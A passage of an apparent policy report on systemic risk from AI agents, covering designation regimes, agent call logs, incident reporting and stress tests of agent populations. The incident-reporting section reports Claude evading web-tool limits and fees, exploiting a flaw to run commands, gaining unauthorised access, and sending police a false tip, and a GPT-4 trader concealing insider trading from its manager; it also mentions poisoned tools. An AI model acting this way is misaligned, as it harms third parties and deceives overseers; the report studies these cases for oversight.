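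In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee use a related measure, Katz centrality, to decide how much protection a regulator should require. It counts every path by which a compromise at one firm could reach others, and gives longer paths less weight:

reach = 1 + t × (direct connections) + t² × (two-step paths) + …

If the strength of contagion, t, is 0.1 and a registry has 10 direct dependents, each with 5 dependents of its own, the registry's reach is 1 for itself, plus 1 for its direct dependents and 0.5 for their dependents, or 2.5 in total. In the model, a firm left to itself considers only the harm that comes back to it. If the network has no loops, that harm is just the 1 for itself, so the registry would buy only 40 percent of the socially best amount of protection. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring each firm to buy the socially best amount cut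 the expected harm by 39 percent. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a supervisor should scale such requirements to a firm's position in the network rather than to its own riskiness. The parameters are illustrative, and the model uses the same contagion strength for every connection.

### Three legal tests

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three laws below that covers every sector, but it mainly concerns what a model can do. It places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. Most of these concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but one is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business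 users in the EU.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's critical third parties regime instead address reliance on suppliers, but only by financial firms.

| | EU AI Act | DORA | UK regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | General-purpose AI models | Technology suppliers | Suppliers of services to financial firms |
| Main test | Capability, presumed from training calculations | How far financial firms rely on the supplier and how easily they could replace it | Whether the supplier's failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it |
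| Sectors | All | Finance | Finance |
| Who designates | European Commission | The EU's three financial supervisory authorities | HM Treasury, the finance ministry |

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the AI Act's threshold because it may exclude a small model embedded in critical infrastructure and include a very large one that few important services use. The Act also ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, although a widely used older model can spread the same error just as far. In finance, they point out, the study of systemic risk focuses on interactions between institutions rather than the properties of a single one. The threshold makes more sense for the Act's other purpose of identifying models that might be dangerous because of their abilities. It does not help identify the registry in the example, which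 is not a model.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That rule is based on reach and is not limited to finance, so it is closer to what a supervisor of agents would need. But the number of users does not measure how well they would cope without the service.

Under DORA, the EU authorities published their first list in November 2025, using the supplier registers that financial firms have to submit. It had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, data suppliers such as Bloomberg, and consultancies such as Accenture. None was a specialist AI developer like OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, so some models may come under oversight indirectly.

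British regulators published their rules for critical third parties in November 2024, but only HM Treasury can designate a company as one. The Treasury Committee of the House of Commons has urged the designation of AI and cloud companies. In July 2026, Shelby wrote that commentators expected major AI and cloud providers to be designated. A month later, Nagaraj and Lee wrote that no regime yet treated a provider of foundation models to financial firms as a critical third party. They see no legal obstacle, because the criteria are how much the service matters, how concentrated reliance on it is and whether firms could replace it, and a widely shared model can meet all three.

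Designating AI companies under DORA and the UK regime would leave a gap outside finance. If hospitals, retailers and logistics firms all came to depend on one agent platform that few banks used, neither regime would apply to it. The AI Act would apply to the underlying model, but on the basis of the model's capability.

### What happened to America's non-banks

The United States has already tried designating individual companies outside banking as systemically important. In 2008, it rescued AIG, an insurance group that had guaranteed huge amounts of other firms' mortgage securities. Congress responded in 2010 by allowing the Financial Stability Oversight Council to place non-bank financial companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision if their distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The council designated AIG and General Electric's lending arm, GE Capital, in July 2013.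 It added two more insurers, Prudential Financial in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014.

MetLife sued and won in March 2016, when a federal judge ruled that the council had broken its own guidance by assuming that MetLife was in distress without assessing how likely that was. The judge also ruled that the council should have considered what designation would cost the company. The Basel Committee, by contrast, leaves out likelihood on principle. An AI supervisor that wanted to follow the Committee would need a law that clearly states that potential damage is enough for designation. Otherwise, a designated company could argue that its model is unlikely to fail, and the supervisor would find that hard to disprove with so few past failures to examine.

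GE Capital instead sold most of its businesses, cut its assets by more than half and moved away from short-term borrowing, and the council ended its designation in June 2016. The company became less dangerous, which supporters of designation can count as a success, although General Electric also had commercial reasons to leave finance. An AI provider might do the equivalent by making its service easy to replace, for example by helping customers keep a tested backup with a competitor. A clear way off the list would give it a reason to do so.

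The council removed AIG in 2017 and Prudential, the last non-bank on its list, in 2018. A power to designate can fall out of use without a change in the law because a few appointed officials decide how to apply it. The bank list has been more durable, partly because supervisors in many countries apply the same published formula every year.

### Caps and surcharges for AI providers

The idea of treating AI providers like large banks predates today's agents. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that high training costs and low running costs tend to concentrate the market for the most advanced models in a few companies. Errors in one model could then affect many industries at once. They also warned that a provider could cut off customers with whom it competes, though this would be a deliberate act rather than a failure in the banking sense.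 They proposed closer scrutiny of systemically important providers and, as a counterpart to bank capital, spending on safety research in proportion to the risks. Such spending might prevent failures, but unlike capital it would not cover losses.

Nagaraj and Lee argue for limits on how many institutions may depend on one model, and for a charge that rises with concentration. They note that existing rules only require an assessment of concentration. Their argument assumes a deliberate attacker, for whom a shared model becomes a more valuable target as more agents use it, but no harder to attack. In one of their examples, the probability of an attack is the number of agents divided by 2,000, and a successful attack does one unit of harm to each agent. Doubling the number of agents from 100 to 200 raises the probability from 5 to 10 percent and quadruples the expected harm, from 5 units to 20.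 Each new customer ignores the extra danger to the others, and the charge would put a price on that danger.

This argument for a surcharge depends on attack costs staying flat as a provider gains users. A provider with more customers can also afford better security, and if that made attacks more expensive in proportion to the number of users, the probability of an attack would stop rising and the argument would fail. Another weakness of caps is that they may do little about shared errors. Spreading agents over more providers would reduce the number that one outage can stop, but Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies behave alike.

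Companies may also game the threshold a supervisor sets. Some banks have cut back their activities just before the year-end reporting date to lower their scores, and in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. An AI developer could keep a training run just below 10^25 calculations or divide its service among subsidiaries. Scoring the whole corporate group, averaging over time and allowing some supervisory judgement would make this harder. But a company that lowers its score by actually becoming easier to replace has done what the supervisor wanted, and the Basel Committee publishes the figures behind its scores so that banks can see how to lower them.

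A more serious objection is that listing a company implies that the government would rescue it. Investors who believe this lend to the company cheaply and worry less about its risks, which encourages it to take more of them. The usual reply is that investors can identify the largest companies without a list, and that the capital surcharge offsets the benefit of cheaper borrowing. This is fairly convincing for banks, which also have to plan for their own orderly failure. It is less convincing for AI until there is an equivalent of extra capital and a way to keep an essential model running after its owner goes bankrupt. If a supervisor published a list before arranging either, it would imply a government guarantee while doing little to limit the risks that the guarantee encourages.

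Designation could also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Vipra and Korinek note that compliance involves large fixed costs, which big companies can bear more easily than new ones, and customers may see designation as a seal of approval. But a surcharge that applies only above a threshold would spare smaller competitors. The danger is greater if the duties extend to all companies, or if customers' regulators start to treat designated suppliers as the safe choice.

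Finally, an annual list may be too slow for AI. The 2026 bank list rests largely on figures from the end of 2025, which does little harm when the same 29 banks appear two years running. The leading AI companies change faster. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek counted Inflection AI among the leading developers of language models, and by the following March most of its staff had left for Microsoft. A supervisor could update its list every quarter, or require a provider to report as soon as its share of an essential service passes a set level. Registries and protocols probably need less frequent review than models, because a company can change models by editing a few settings, but switching to a new shared standard is useful only if others switch too.

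## Reporting and mapping the connections between agents

A supervisor has to know who relies on whom to judge which nodes matter most. Nobody knew this about Lehman Brothers when it failed. The group had thousands of legal entities and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, most of them negotiated privately with banks, funds and companies. Each of these firms knew its own contracts with Lehman, but no authority had a list of them all. Even comparing two firms' records was slow, because they often used different names for the same company.

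### What finance built after Lehman

One remedy was the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that belongs to a single legal entity anywhere in the world. A public database links each code to the entity's official name and address and, in many cases, its parent company. If one bank lists a counterparty as "Lehman Intl" and another lists one as "LB Europe", the codes show whether they are the same firm.

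Trade repositories are databases of derivatives contracts. In 2009, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that firms should report privately negotiated derivatives to these databases. In the EU, both sides of a contract report it by the end of the next working day, so supervisors can check one report against the other. If a bank reports that a fund owes it €40 million and the fund reports a debt of €25 million, at least one of the reports is wrong. The check works only if software can match the two reports, and in the early years it often could not because the two sides had used different reference numbers.

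Coverage was also uneven. The investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021 after building up huge positions through several banks, none of which could see what Archegos owed the others. The US rule requiring firms to report the kind of contracts behind those positions took effect only that November.

The newest remedy is the register of technology suppliers that EU financial firms must keep under DORA. Almost 1,000 firms took part in a 2024 trial, in which they were only expected to do their best, according to ESMA (2024), the EU's securities regulator. Only 6.5 percent of the registers passed all 116 quality checks, and half of the rest failed fewer than five. Firms still often use company codes, including the LEI, inconsistently, according to *The DORA Register of Information*, a guide by the consultancy Projective Group. In 2026, the European Banking Authority added a further review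 of the registers' contents because of quality problems, and firms were told they might have to resubmit in April, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*.

The 2025 registers were still good enough for the EU authorities to draw up their list of critical suppliers, according to *DORA Register of Information on third-party ICT service providers*, a notice from the Belgian regulator FSMA. Rough data can show that hundreds of banks use the same cloud company, but tracing a failure from one firm to the next requires much more accurate data, because a single wrong code loses the link between two firms.

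### A record for agents

An equivalent system for agents would need to give each agent an identity tied to the person or company responsible for it. It would also need a configuration record listing the model version and the tools the agent can use, much as DORA's register lists suppliers. Finally, it would need a call log recording each request that an agent sends to another organisation's agent or software, as a trade repository records contracts.

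Suppose a pharmacy chain's agent orders antibiotics from a wholesaler's agent. A short record of the order might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What could fill it today |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The pharmacy chain's 20-character code | Legal entity identifier |
| Agent | Restocking agent 7 | An agent card, which the owner writes |
| Model | Name and version number | The owner's log, if the provider discloses updates |
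| Tools | Stock database, ordering system | A log in the OpenTelemetry format |
| Other party | The wholesaler's sales agent | The wholesaler's agent card |
| Task number | A number shared by every call in the task | Tracing software, if each company passes the number on |
| Request and time | 400 boxes, 14:02:11 | Both companies' logs |
| Authority | Up to $5,000 without human approval | The owner's permission system |
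| Result | Order accepted | A receipt signed by the wholesaler, so far mainly a research idea |

The first four entries change fairly slowly, so an agent registry could hold them. Existing registries are mainly directories for finding agents and tools, and joining is voluntary. The remaining entries exist only in logs.

Agent cards come from A2A, an agent-to-agent protocol that Google introduced in 2025. A card gives the agent's name, its provider and the services it offers. But anyone can write a card, so the wholesaler also needs proof that the agent acts for the pharmacy chain. A digitally signed version of the LEI could supply this proof for companies' agents but not for consumers' agents, because private individuals do not have LEIs.

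OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, step by step. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenTelemetry already has a format for agents and their tools but lacks details that finance needs, such as the intent behind an order. The paper also notes that vendors update hosted models without notice, so a firm may not be running the model it tested.

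Who can require such records depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation that runs every agent in a system can govern all of them, so it could log everything. Where several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, those rules could require records. On the open internet, no central authority can demand them, and some agents will never register.

### A supplier that neither firm can see

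Company records alone can miss a common exposure. For example, if a retailer and a hospital each report two suppliers, a supervisor could also ask the two agent platforms for their suppliers to check whether any overlap.

| Who reports | Suppliers reported |
|---|---|
| Retailer | Platform A, payment service B |
| Hospital | Platform C, scheduling tool D |
| Platform A | Registry E |
| Platform C | Registry E |

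The retailer's and hospital's reports list no supplier in common. Their shared dependence on registry E appears only when the supervisor combines the platforms' reports. Even then, unless both platforms use the same code for the registry, the map will show two suppliers if platform A gives the registry's trading name and platform C gives its parent company's name.

Suppose that each of the four direct suppliers fails on 1 percent of days, and that the retailer and the hospital each need both of their suppliers to operate. Each stops on about 2 percent of days. If the failures are independent, both stop on the same day about once in seven years. But if platforms A and C both fail whenever registry E does, and only then, the retailer and the hospital stop together on nearly four days a year. Neither could tell the difference from its own outage figures.

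DORA's register has a section for the chain of companies behind each supplier, which is meant to solve this problem, but financial firms still depend on their suppliers to disclose that chain. Outside finance, a supervisor would probably learn more by questioning a few dozen platforms than by questioning the thousands of companies that use them.

### Connections that last seconds

The dependencies in that example are static. A platform that uses a registry in March will probably still use it in June, so a quarterly return can record the link. Agents also form connections while they work. The pharmacy chain's agent might find a new wholesaler in a registry, exchange messages with the wholesaler's agent for ten minutes and never contact it again. A supervisor who took a snapshot at the end of a 90-day quarter would have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of catching that connection.

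Companies could instead list every agent they dealt with during the quarter, but such a list wouldn't record the order of events. Suppose the wholesaler's agent sends a price list to a courier's agent on Monday and receives a corrupted file from the pharmacy's agent on Tuesday. A map built from the quarterly lists would show a path from the pharmacy to the courier through the wholesaler. The corruption could not have followed that path, because the courier's only contact with the wholesaler was on Monday, before the wholesaler received the file.

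Bank positions also change daily, so regulators collect trade data daily. A derivatives contract often lasts for months or years, so a next-day report is useful for nearly all of the contract's life. An agent's call, by contrast, is over before any daily report arrives. Investigators can use call logs to explain a failure, and researchers can use them to learn how failures usually spread, but daily reports would come too late to stop a fast cascade.

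Even the static part of the record can go out of date. Ren and colleagues note that an agent may start to call new tools or trade more often after its prompt or model changes.

### What researchers record about trading agents

Ren and colleagues surveyed research on trading agents and found no study that recorded coordination across firms in a live market. They checked each study for ten kinds of evidence, such as time-stamped inputs, messages between agents and human approvals. Almost all the studies that captured messages between agents did so inside one firm's system or a simulated market. Good records of agents should be easier to find in finance than elsewhere, because financial firms already have to document their trades.

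The survey covers only published research, so trading firms may keep better logs internally. But those logs would be private, and each would show only one firm's side of an interaction. Ren and colleagues also found no supervisory text that prescribes a record format for agents.

They use an invented trade to show what a full record would allow. On day 1, an agent receives a false headline saying that the chip maker NVIDIA has been upgraded, and it stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 on day 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. With complete records, the reviewer can trace the loss back to the headline and find that the original news feed never carried it. The reviewer can then identify both orders that were based on the belief and leave an unrelated bond trade alone. The broker's statement also shows that the agent holds 2,800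 shares, not the 3,000 in its own books, because the broker filled only part of the second order.

A reviewer needs five things to reconstruct a decision like this: the inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version and any human intervention. No study that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded all five, and the most complete recorded three.

An agent's own explanation of its decisions is not a reliable check on them. In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4 play a trader who had to improve results, and gave it inside information. It usually used the information illegally and seldom admitted this to its manager. Rerunning the agent is not a reliable check either, because the most advanced models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model and task.

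Failures are also hard to trace even with good logs. In a test outside finance, the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. These cases involved agents working together in one system. Tracing a failure through several companies, each with its own log format and legal team, would presumably be harder.

Supervisors could commission a study of herding among trading agents now, without imposing any new reporting duty. Several public competitions let agents trade with real money and record the trades on a blockchain, where anyone can verify them. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied a standard measure of herding to this data.

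### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reports show which connections have already caused trouble. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents under DORA, about a third of which affected more than one country, according to XBRL International's *First DORA incident reports reported on* (2026). Almost a third began outside the reporting firm, for example at a supplier or another financial firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). No single bank could have worked out these proportions. They are approximate because reporting practices differ between countries and parts of the financial industry.

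Much of what the public knows about incidents with AI agents comes from the agents' developers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around fees or access tokens to reach data, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on its web tool. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task.

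Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, it submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, presenting itself as someone who might know about a case. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

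Detection took 72 days and notification another nine, so a strict reporting deadline would have removed only a small part of the delay. The police already had the tip in their records, marked as spam, but did not know that it came from an AI model. Anthropic had the rest of the information. If the form had included an agent identifier, the police could have contacted the company in July.

Developers can keep logs and still miss the incidents in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed, and Anthropic identified it only in August. The company then widened the search to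 about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

Members of Congress complained in a letter, published by the office of US Representative Casar, that Anthropic had withheld information they had requested. According to the letter, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. This timing suggests that sharing reports has practical value, because developers can learn what to look for from each other's incidents. The dispute also shows that voluntary disclosure has limits.

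A reporting rule modelled on DORA would probably not have covered the false tip, because DORA requires reports only of major incidents and the spam filter prevented any serious harm. A regulator could also ask for short summaries of minor incidents. These would be particularly useful for agents, since a mistake that is harmless when one copy of a model makes it may cause serious harm when another copy repeats it elsewhere.

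### Privacy, secrecy, security and cost

A log of agents' calls would contain sensitive information about people. A record that a consumer's agent contacted a cancer clinic reveals a great deal about that person, even without the contents of the messages, whereas the pharmacy's order reveals little about any one patient. Call logs can also expose a company's prices, suppliers and methods. EU trade repositories limit a similar risk in finance by showing individual contracts to supervisors and publishing only totals. That protects trade secrets fairly well, but it doesn't settle whether a government should be able to see which clinic someone's agent contacted.

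A complete map would also help attackers. They can already guess that the biggest cloud companies are important, but the map would also reveal less obvious targets, such as an obscure registry on which half the ecosystem depends. Anthropic withheld the names of most organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A safer arrangement would leave detailed logs with the companies and give the supervisor a short index and the power to demand the logs after an incident. However, a company might alter or delete its logs. US rules for brokers address that risk by requiring either storage that nobody can overwrite or an audit trail from which an altered record can be restored.

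Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. If a million agents each made 1,000 calls a day and each record took up 2 kilobytes, six months of records would fill about 360 terabytes, which costs less than $10,000 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Reading the records is much more expensive. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At one minute each, reviewing them would have taken one person about 77 working years, so Anthropic used Claude. An AI reviewer makes the work affordable, but it may share blind spots with the agents it checks.

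### Whether a sample would be enough

Supervisors may not need a complete map. To estimate how many companies rely on one model, they could survey 1,000 randomly chosen companies. If 30 percent of the sample use the model, the true share is probably between 27 and 33 percent. The model providers could give better figures, although those that sell through cloud companies may not know who all their users are. Researchers can also give models the same tasks and measure whether they make the same errors, as Ross and colleagues did, which doesn't require any company's logs.

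Samples are much worse at finding small but critical nodes. Suppose only five of 100,000 companies deal directly with a registry, but thousands of others depend on those five. A random sample of 1,000 companies has about a 5 percent chance of including any of the five. A supervisor would have to ask the large platforms about their suppliers.

Sampling calls has a similar problem, which better design can solve. If every company keeps a random 1 percent of its calls, all three calls in a chain between different companies are kept only one time in a million. If the companies instead keep every call whose shared task number ends in 00, they have complete records of 1 percent of tasks. Researchers could use these records to estimate the branching ratio for agents with different owners. The sample would still miss most rare failures.

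*AI Agents in Financial Markets* includes how much supervisors can see as a factor in its model of systemic risk, but it does not test the full model, and there is no good evidence yet on how much visibility is enough. While connections between different companies' agents are still rare, a supervisor could reasonably begin with a register of suppliers, totals from model providers and incident reports, and collect sampled calls later. Companies would need to keep their own logs from the start, because missing records cannot be recovered after a failure.

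## Stress tests for populations of agents

A map of an agent ecosystem shows which companies rely on the same node, but not what they would do if that node failed or whether their reactions would make the damage worse. Bank supervisors use stress tests to answer these questions about banks, and researchers have begun to build small versions in which the participants are AI agents.

### How the 2009 bank test worked

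At the start of 2009, investors did not know which large American banks could survive a deeper recession. Three federal agencies examined the 19 largest at the same time and published the results on 7 May. Those banks held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system, and more than 150 specialists worked on the review, according to Bernanke (2009), in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. The test had four steps:

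1. Supervisors wrote a scenario. It described a recession worse than most forecasters expected, with house prices falling 22 percent in 2009 and unemployment above 10 percent in 2010.
2. Each bank estimated its losses over two years, and examiners checked and adjusted the estimates. The total came to about $600 billion.
3. Supervisors added each bank's expected earnings to its capital and subtracted its losses. They compared the remainder with a minimum of 6 percent of the bank's assets, weighted by risk.
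4. A bank below the minimum had 30 days to produce a plan and six months to raise the missing capital.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $8 billion of capital. In the scenario it loses $7 billion and earns $3 billion, so it ends with $4 billion. The minimum is $6 billion, so the bank has to raise $2 billion.

Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explained that they could raise it privately or take it from a government programme. Nearly all of it came from private sources. The government's offer probably made it safer to publish bad results, because depositors and lenders knew where the missing capital would come from if investors refused to provide it.

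### Tests in which firms react to one another

The 2009 test applied the same recession to every bank but calculated each bank's losses separately. Supervisors did not work out what would happen if several banks tried to sell the same assets at once. A system-wide exercise covers this by running in rounds, so that firms can respond to what the others did.

The Bank of England (2024) calls its system-wide exploratory scenario the first exercise of its kind in the world. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, according to FIN's *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024). In November 2023, the Bank sent them a scenario with ten days of severe shocks to interest rates and asset prices, and they reported how they would respond. The Bank then based a second round on those responses. It found that some hedge funds and similar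 firms would be unable to get the funding they needed (Insurance Journal, 2024).

A test of single firms could miss such a shortage. Suppose ten funds each plan to borrow £1 billion from the same bank in a crisis, but the bank will lend only £6 billion in total. Each plan looks sound on its own, but four of the funds would have to sell assets instead, and the second round can start from those sales.

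A reverse stress test starts with the collapse of a firm or a market and works backwards to find what could cause it. This helps when the designers of an ordinary test might choose the wrong scenario. However, it can only find causes that are possible in the designers' model of the system.

### Translating the parts

A stress test for agents could simulate a technical fault, an attack or false information. An attacker could, for example, poison a tool by altering it to feed harmful instructions to the agents that use it.

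| Scenario | What to measure | What could count as failing | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model update | How many agents make the same error, and how long owners take to restore the old version | An essential service makes errors for longer than a set time | The developer, and owners who accept updates automatically |
| Poisoned tool | How many agents follow the instructions and pass them on | Harm reaches organisations that do not use the tool | The tool's operator and the agent platforms |
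| Provider outage | How many organisations cannot do essential work | The number exceeds a set limit | Customers without a backup, and the backup providers |
| Misleading news | How far the agents' reactions move a price or use up a stock of goods | The disruption is much worse than it would be without agents | The agents' owners, and the broker or marketplace |

The last two columns are the hardest to fill in. A bank that fails its test can raise capital and is clearly responsible for doing so, but a failure in a test of agents may come from the combined choices of companies that each behaved sensibly.

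### A provider outage, round by round

In this invented example, 1,000 organisations, some of them hospitals, run agents on models from three providers. Provider A has 500 customers, B has 300 and C has 200. B and C each have room for 100 more. In the test scenario, A goes offline for 24 hours. An organisation fails if it cannot do its essential work four hours after the outage begins, and the system fails if more than 100 organisations fail.

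In the first round, the organisers ask A's customers what they would do. 350 say they would switch to B, 100 would switch to C, and 50 would have staff do the work by hand. Each plan would work if only one organisation needed it, so all 500 would pass if tested separately.

In the second round, the organisers show the providers the combined plans. C would have 300 customers, exactly as many as it has room for. B would have 650 customers but room for only 400. If B keeps serving its existing customers and turns away 250 newcomers, those 250 organisations cannot work, and the system fails the test by 150.

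The result is far worse if B accepts everyone. Its service fails under the load, and all 650 customers lose access. In the third round, their agents automatically try C, which now has 950 customers and fails too. Only the 50 organisations that planned to work by hand are still operating.

In the test, a cheap rule that lets B refuse new customers cuts the number of stranded organisations from 950 to 250. Reducing it to 100 would be expensive, because another 150 organisations would need either reserved capacity at a provider or staff who could take over. Somebody would also have to decide whether hospitals get the spare places first.

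A reverse test of the same system might assume that more than half the organisations lose their agents and look for the smallest cause. If B has no rule for refusing customers, a partial outage at A is enough. Suppose it affects 145 of A's customers, who switch in the same proportions as before, while A accepts no new customers during repairs. About 101 of them move to B, which puts it one customer over capacity, and it stops. B's customers then move to C, which also stops. In total, 630 organisations lose their agents, although A is still serving 355 customers. Real services usually slow down before they stop, so the threshold would be less exact, but an ordinary test of a complete outage would not reveal it at all.

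### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

A calculation like this one is only as good as its assumptions about how participants react, and researchers have started to measure how AI traders react. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment on herding, defined as ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. The original experiment used 32 finance professionals in London.

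In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, and sees the price and all earlier trades. Traders state in advance what they will do after a good hint and after a bad one. A computer then picks one trader, carries out that trader's decision and updates the price. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

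In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders do best by following their own hints. The AI traders did this in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. The AI traders never herded, while the professionals herded in about 5 percent of decisions. In 9 percent of decisions, the AI traders ignored their hints and traded against the crowd.

In another version, the price adjusts too slowly to earlier trades, so copying other traders can be profitable. The AI traders still followed their own hints 97 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the professionals. Again they never herded, even though herding would have been most profitable in more than a third of their decisions.

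The models' explanations show why. In one session, after four purchases and one sale, the price had reached only 62. The earlier trades alone implied that the asset was worth about 92 on average. A good hint would raise that to 96 and a bad one would lower it to 83, so buying was the right choice either way. Claude 3.7 ignored the earlier trades. It valued the asset at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one, so it would have sold after a bad hint. The model avoided following the crowd by overlooking evidence, which is less reassuring than if it had used independent judgement.

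This behavior is also easy to change. When Hansen and Lee told the models when copying would be profitable, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions in the second version. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance, since it wants them to make money.

In the revised paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) used the frequencies they had measured to simulate markets lasting 100 trading periods. With the profit-guided agents, the price usually reached the true value faster than with ordinary AI agents or people, and in at least three-quarters of runs it ended within 0.13 of that value. But in a few runs, early wrong hints started a chain of copying, and in the worst one the final price was off by 99.99 out of a possible 100. A supervisor who looked only at typical runs would miss these failures and approve the agents.

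### How many agents it takes to crash a market

Wang and Saxena's simulation, in which 400 agents crashed a market after reading a fake headline, also shows how the danger grows with the number of agents. Wang and Saxena first measured how three models react by showing each one 108 market situations three times, with and without a report that the company was under investigation for its accounting. They then gave simulated agents the models' probabilities of buying and selling.

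Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below the asset's true value of $100. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5 percent as a crash and ran each setting 50 times. With agents based on the model DeepSeek, the headline crashed the market in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents, 30 percent with 150, 92 percent with 200 and 100 percent with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results.

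Two hundred agents held 60,000 shares between them. When they sold, the price fell by more than the 2.6 percent it would fall in the same market during an ordinary sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The fall was larger because each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes.

The exact threshold depends on the simulated market. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run, which is about 1 percent of the number of accounts with trading agents that Robinhood reported. Staggering the agents' decisions raised the threshold but did not remove it. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs, but 600 still did so in 97 percent.

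A model can pass one scenario and fail another. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna crashed the market after the headline, but they did not trade on price movements alone, so they had no effect on a crash that began elsewhere. DeepSeek agents sold as the price fell. With 400 of them in the market, an outside shock lowered the price by 17.3 percent, compared with 9.2 percent without them.

The simulation also showed that a safety measure can backfire. Many investors use a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically once a loss reaches a set level. When every agent had a stop-loss at 3 percent, 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half, because each wave of sales triggered the next. The same thing happens in the example of the banks that all shrink at once. A limit that stopped the agents from trading, instead of making them sell, avoided the collapse. The trading pause that US exchanges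 apply to large stocks did not help after the fake headline. It never started in 300 runs, because it compares the price with a recent average, which was also falling.

### Why the herding results differ

Hansen and Lee suggest that AI traders could make markets calmer, while Wang and Saxena's agents all rush to sell. The results are compatible because the agents in the two studies received different information.

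Hansen and Lee's traders each received a separate hint, so wrong hints tended to cancel out, whereas Wang and Saxena's agents all read the same false headline and were wrong in the same way. Agents that trust their own information therefore make a market steadier when that information varies, but more fragile when it all comes from the same source. This explanation also fits Ross and colleagues' agents, which mispriced an asset after reading the same false comments.

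"Herding" can also refer to different behaviors. Hansen and Lee looked for imitation and deliberately left aside the risk that many firms use the same model, whereas Wang and Saxena's agents did not need to imitate anyone to sell together. Hansen and Lee's traders also acted one at a time and traded a single unit, which gave the price time to adjust.

Hansen and Lee expect AI to make reactions to news more varied, but that seems doubtful if most agents read the same news feeds. A useful stress test would vary the number of independent news sources as well as the number of models.

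### Language models as bank depositors

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) used language models in a different role, as substitutes for human depositors. They modelled three banks with 50 depositors each: Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023; First Republic, which failed that May; and a safer regional bank. In every round, GPT-4.1 mini received a description of a depositor and the bank's condition, the share of depositors who had just withdrawn, and messages from other depositors. It then chose whether to withdraw or stay, and could post a message for others to read in the next round.

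In the main run with language-model depositors, the banks failed in the same order as the real ones. Silicon Valley Bank lost 30 percent of its deposits, then First Republic lost 40 percent. The regional bank lost 6 percent and survived. Rajan and Ruaño also tried 245 combinations of settings, 20 times each, and switched connections on and off: some depositors had accounts at both banks, depositors at the same bank could read one another's posts, and bad news about Silicon Valley Bank could directly raise First Republic's perceived risk.

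| Connections switched on | Runs in which First Republic failed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Bad news only | 1 |
| Posts only | 1 |
| Shared depositors only | 4 |
| Shared depositors and posts | 13 |
| All three | 17 |

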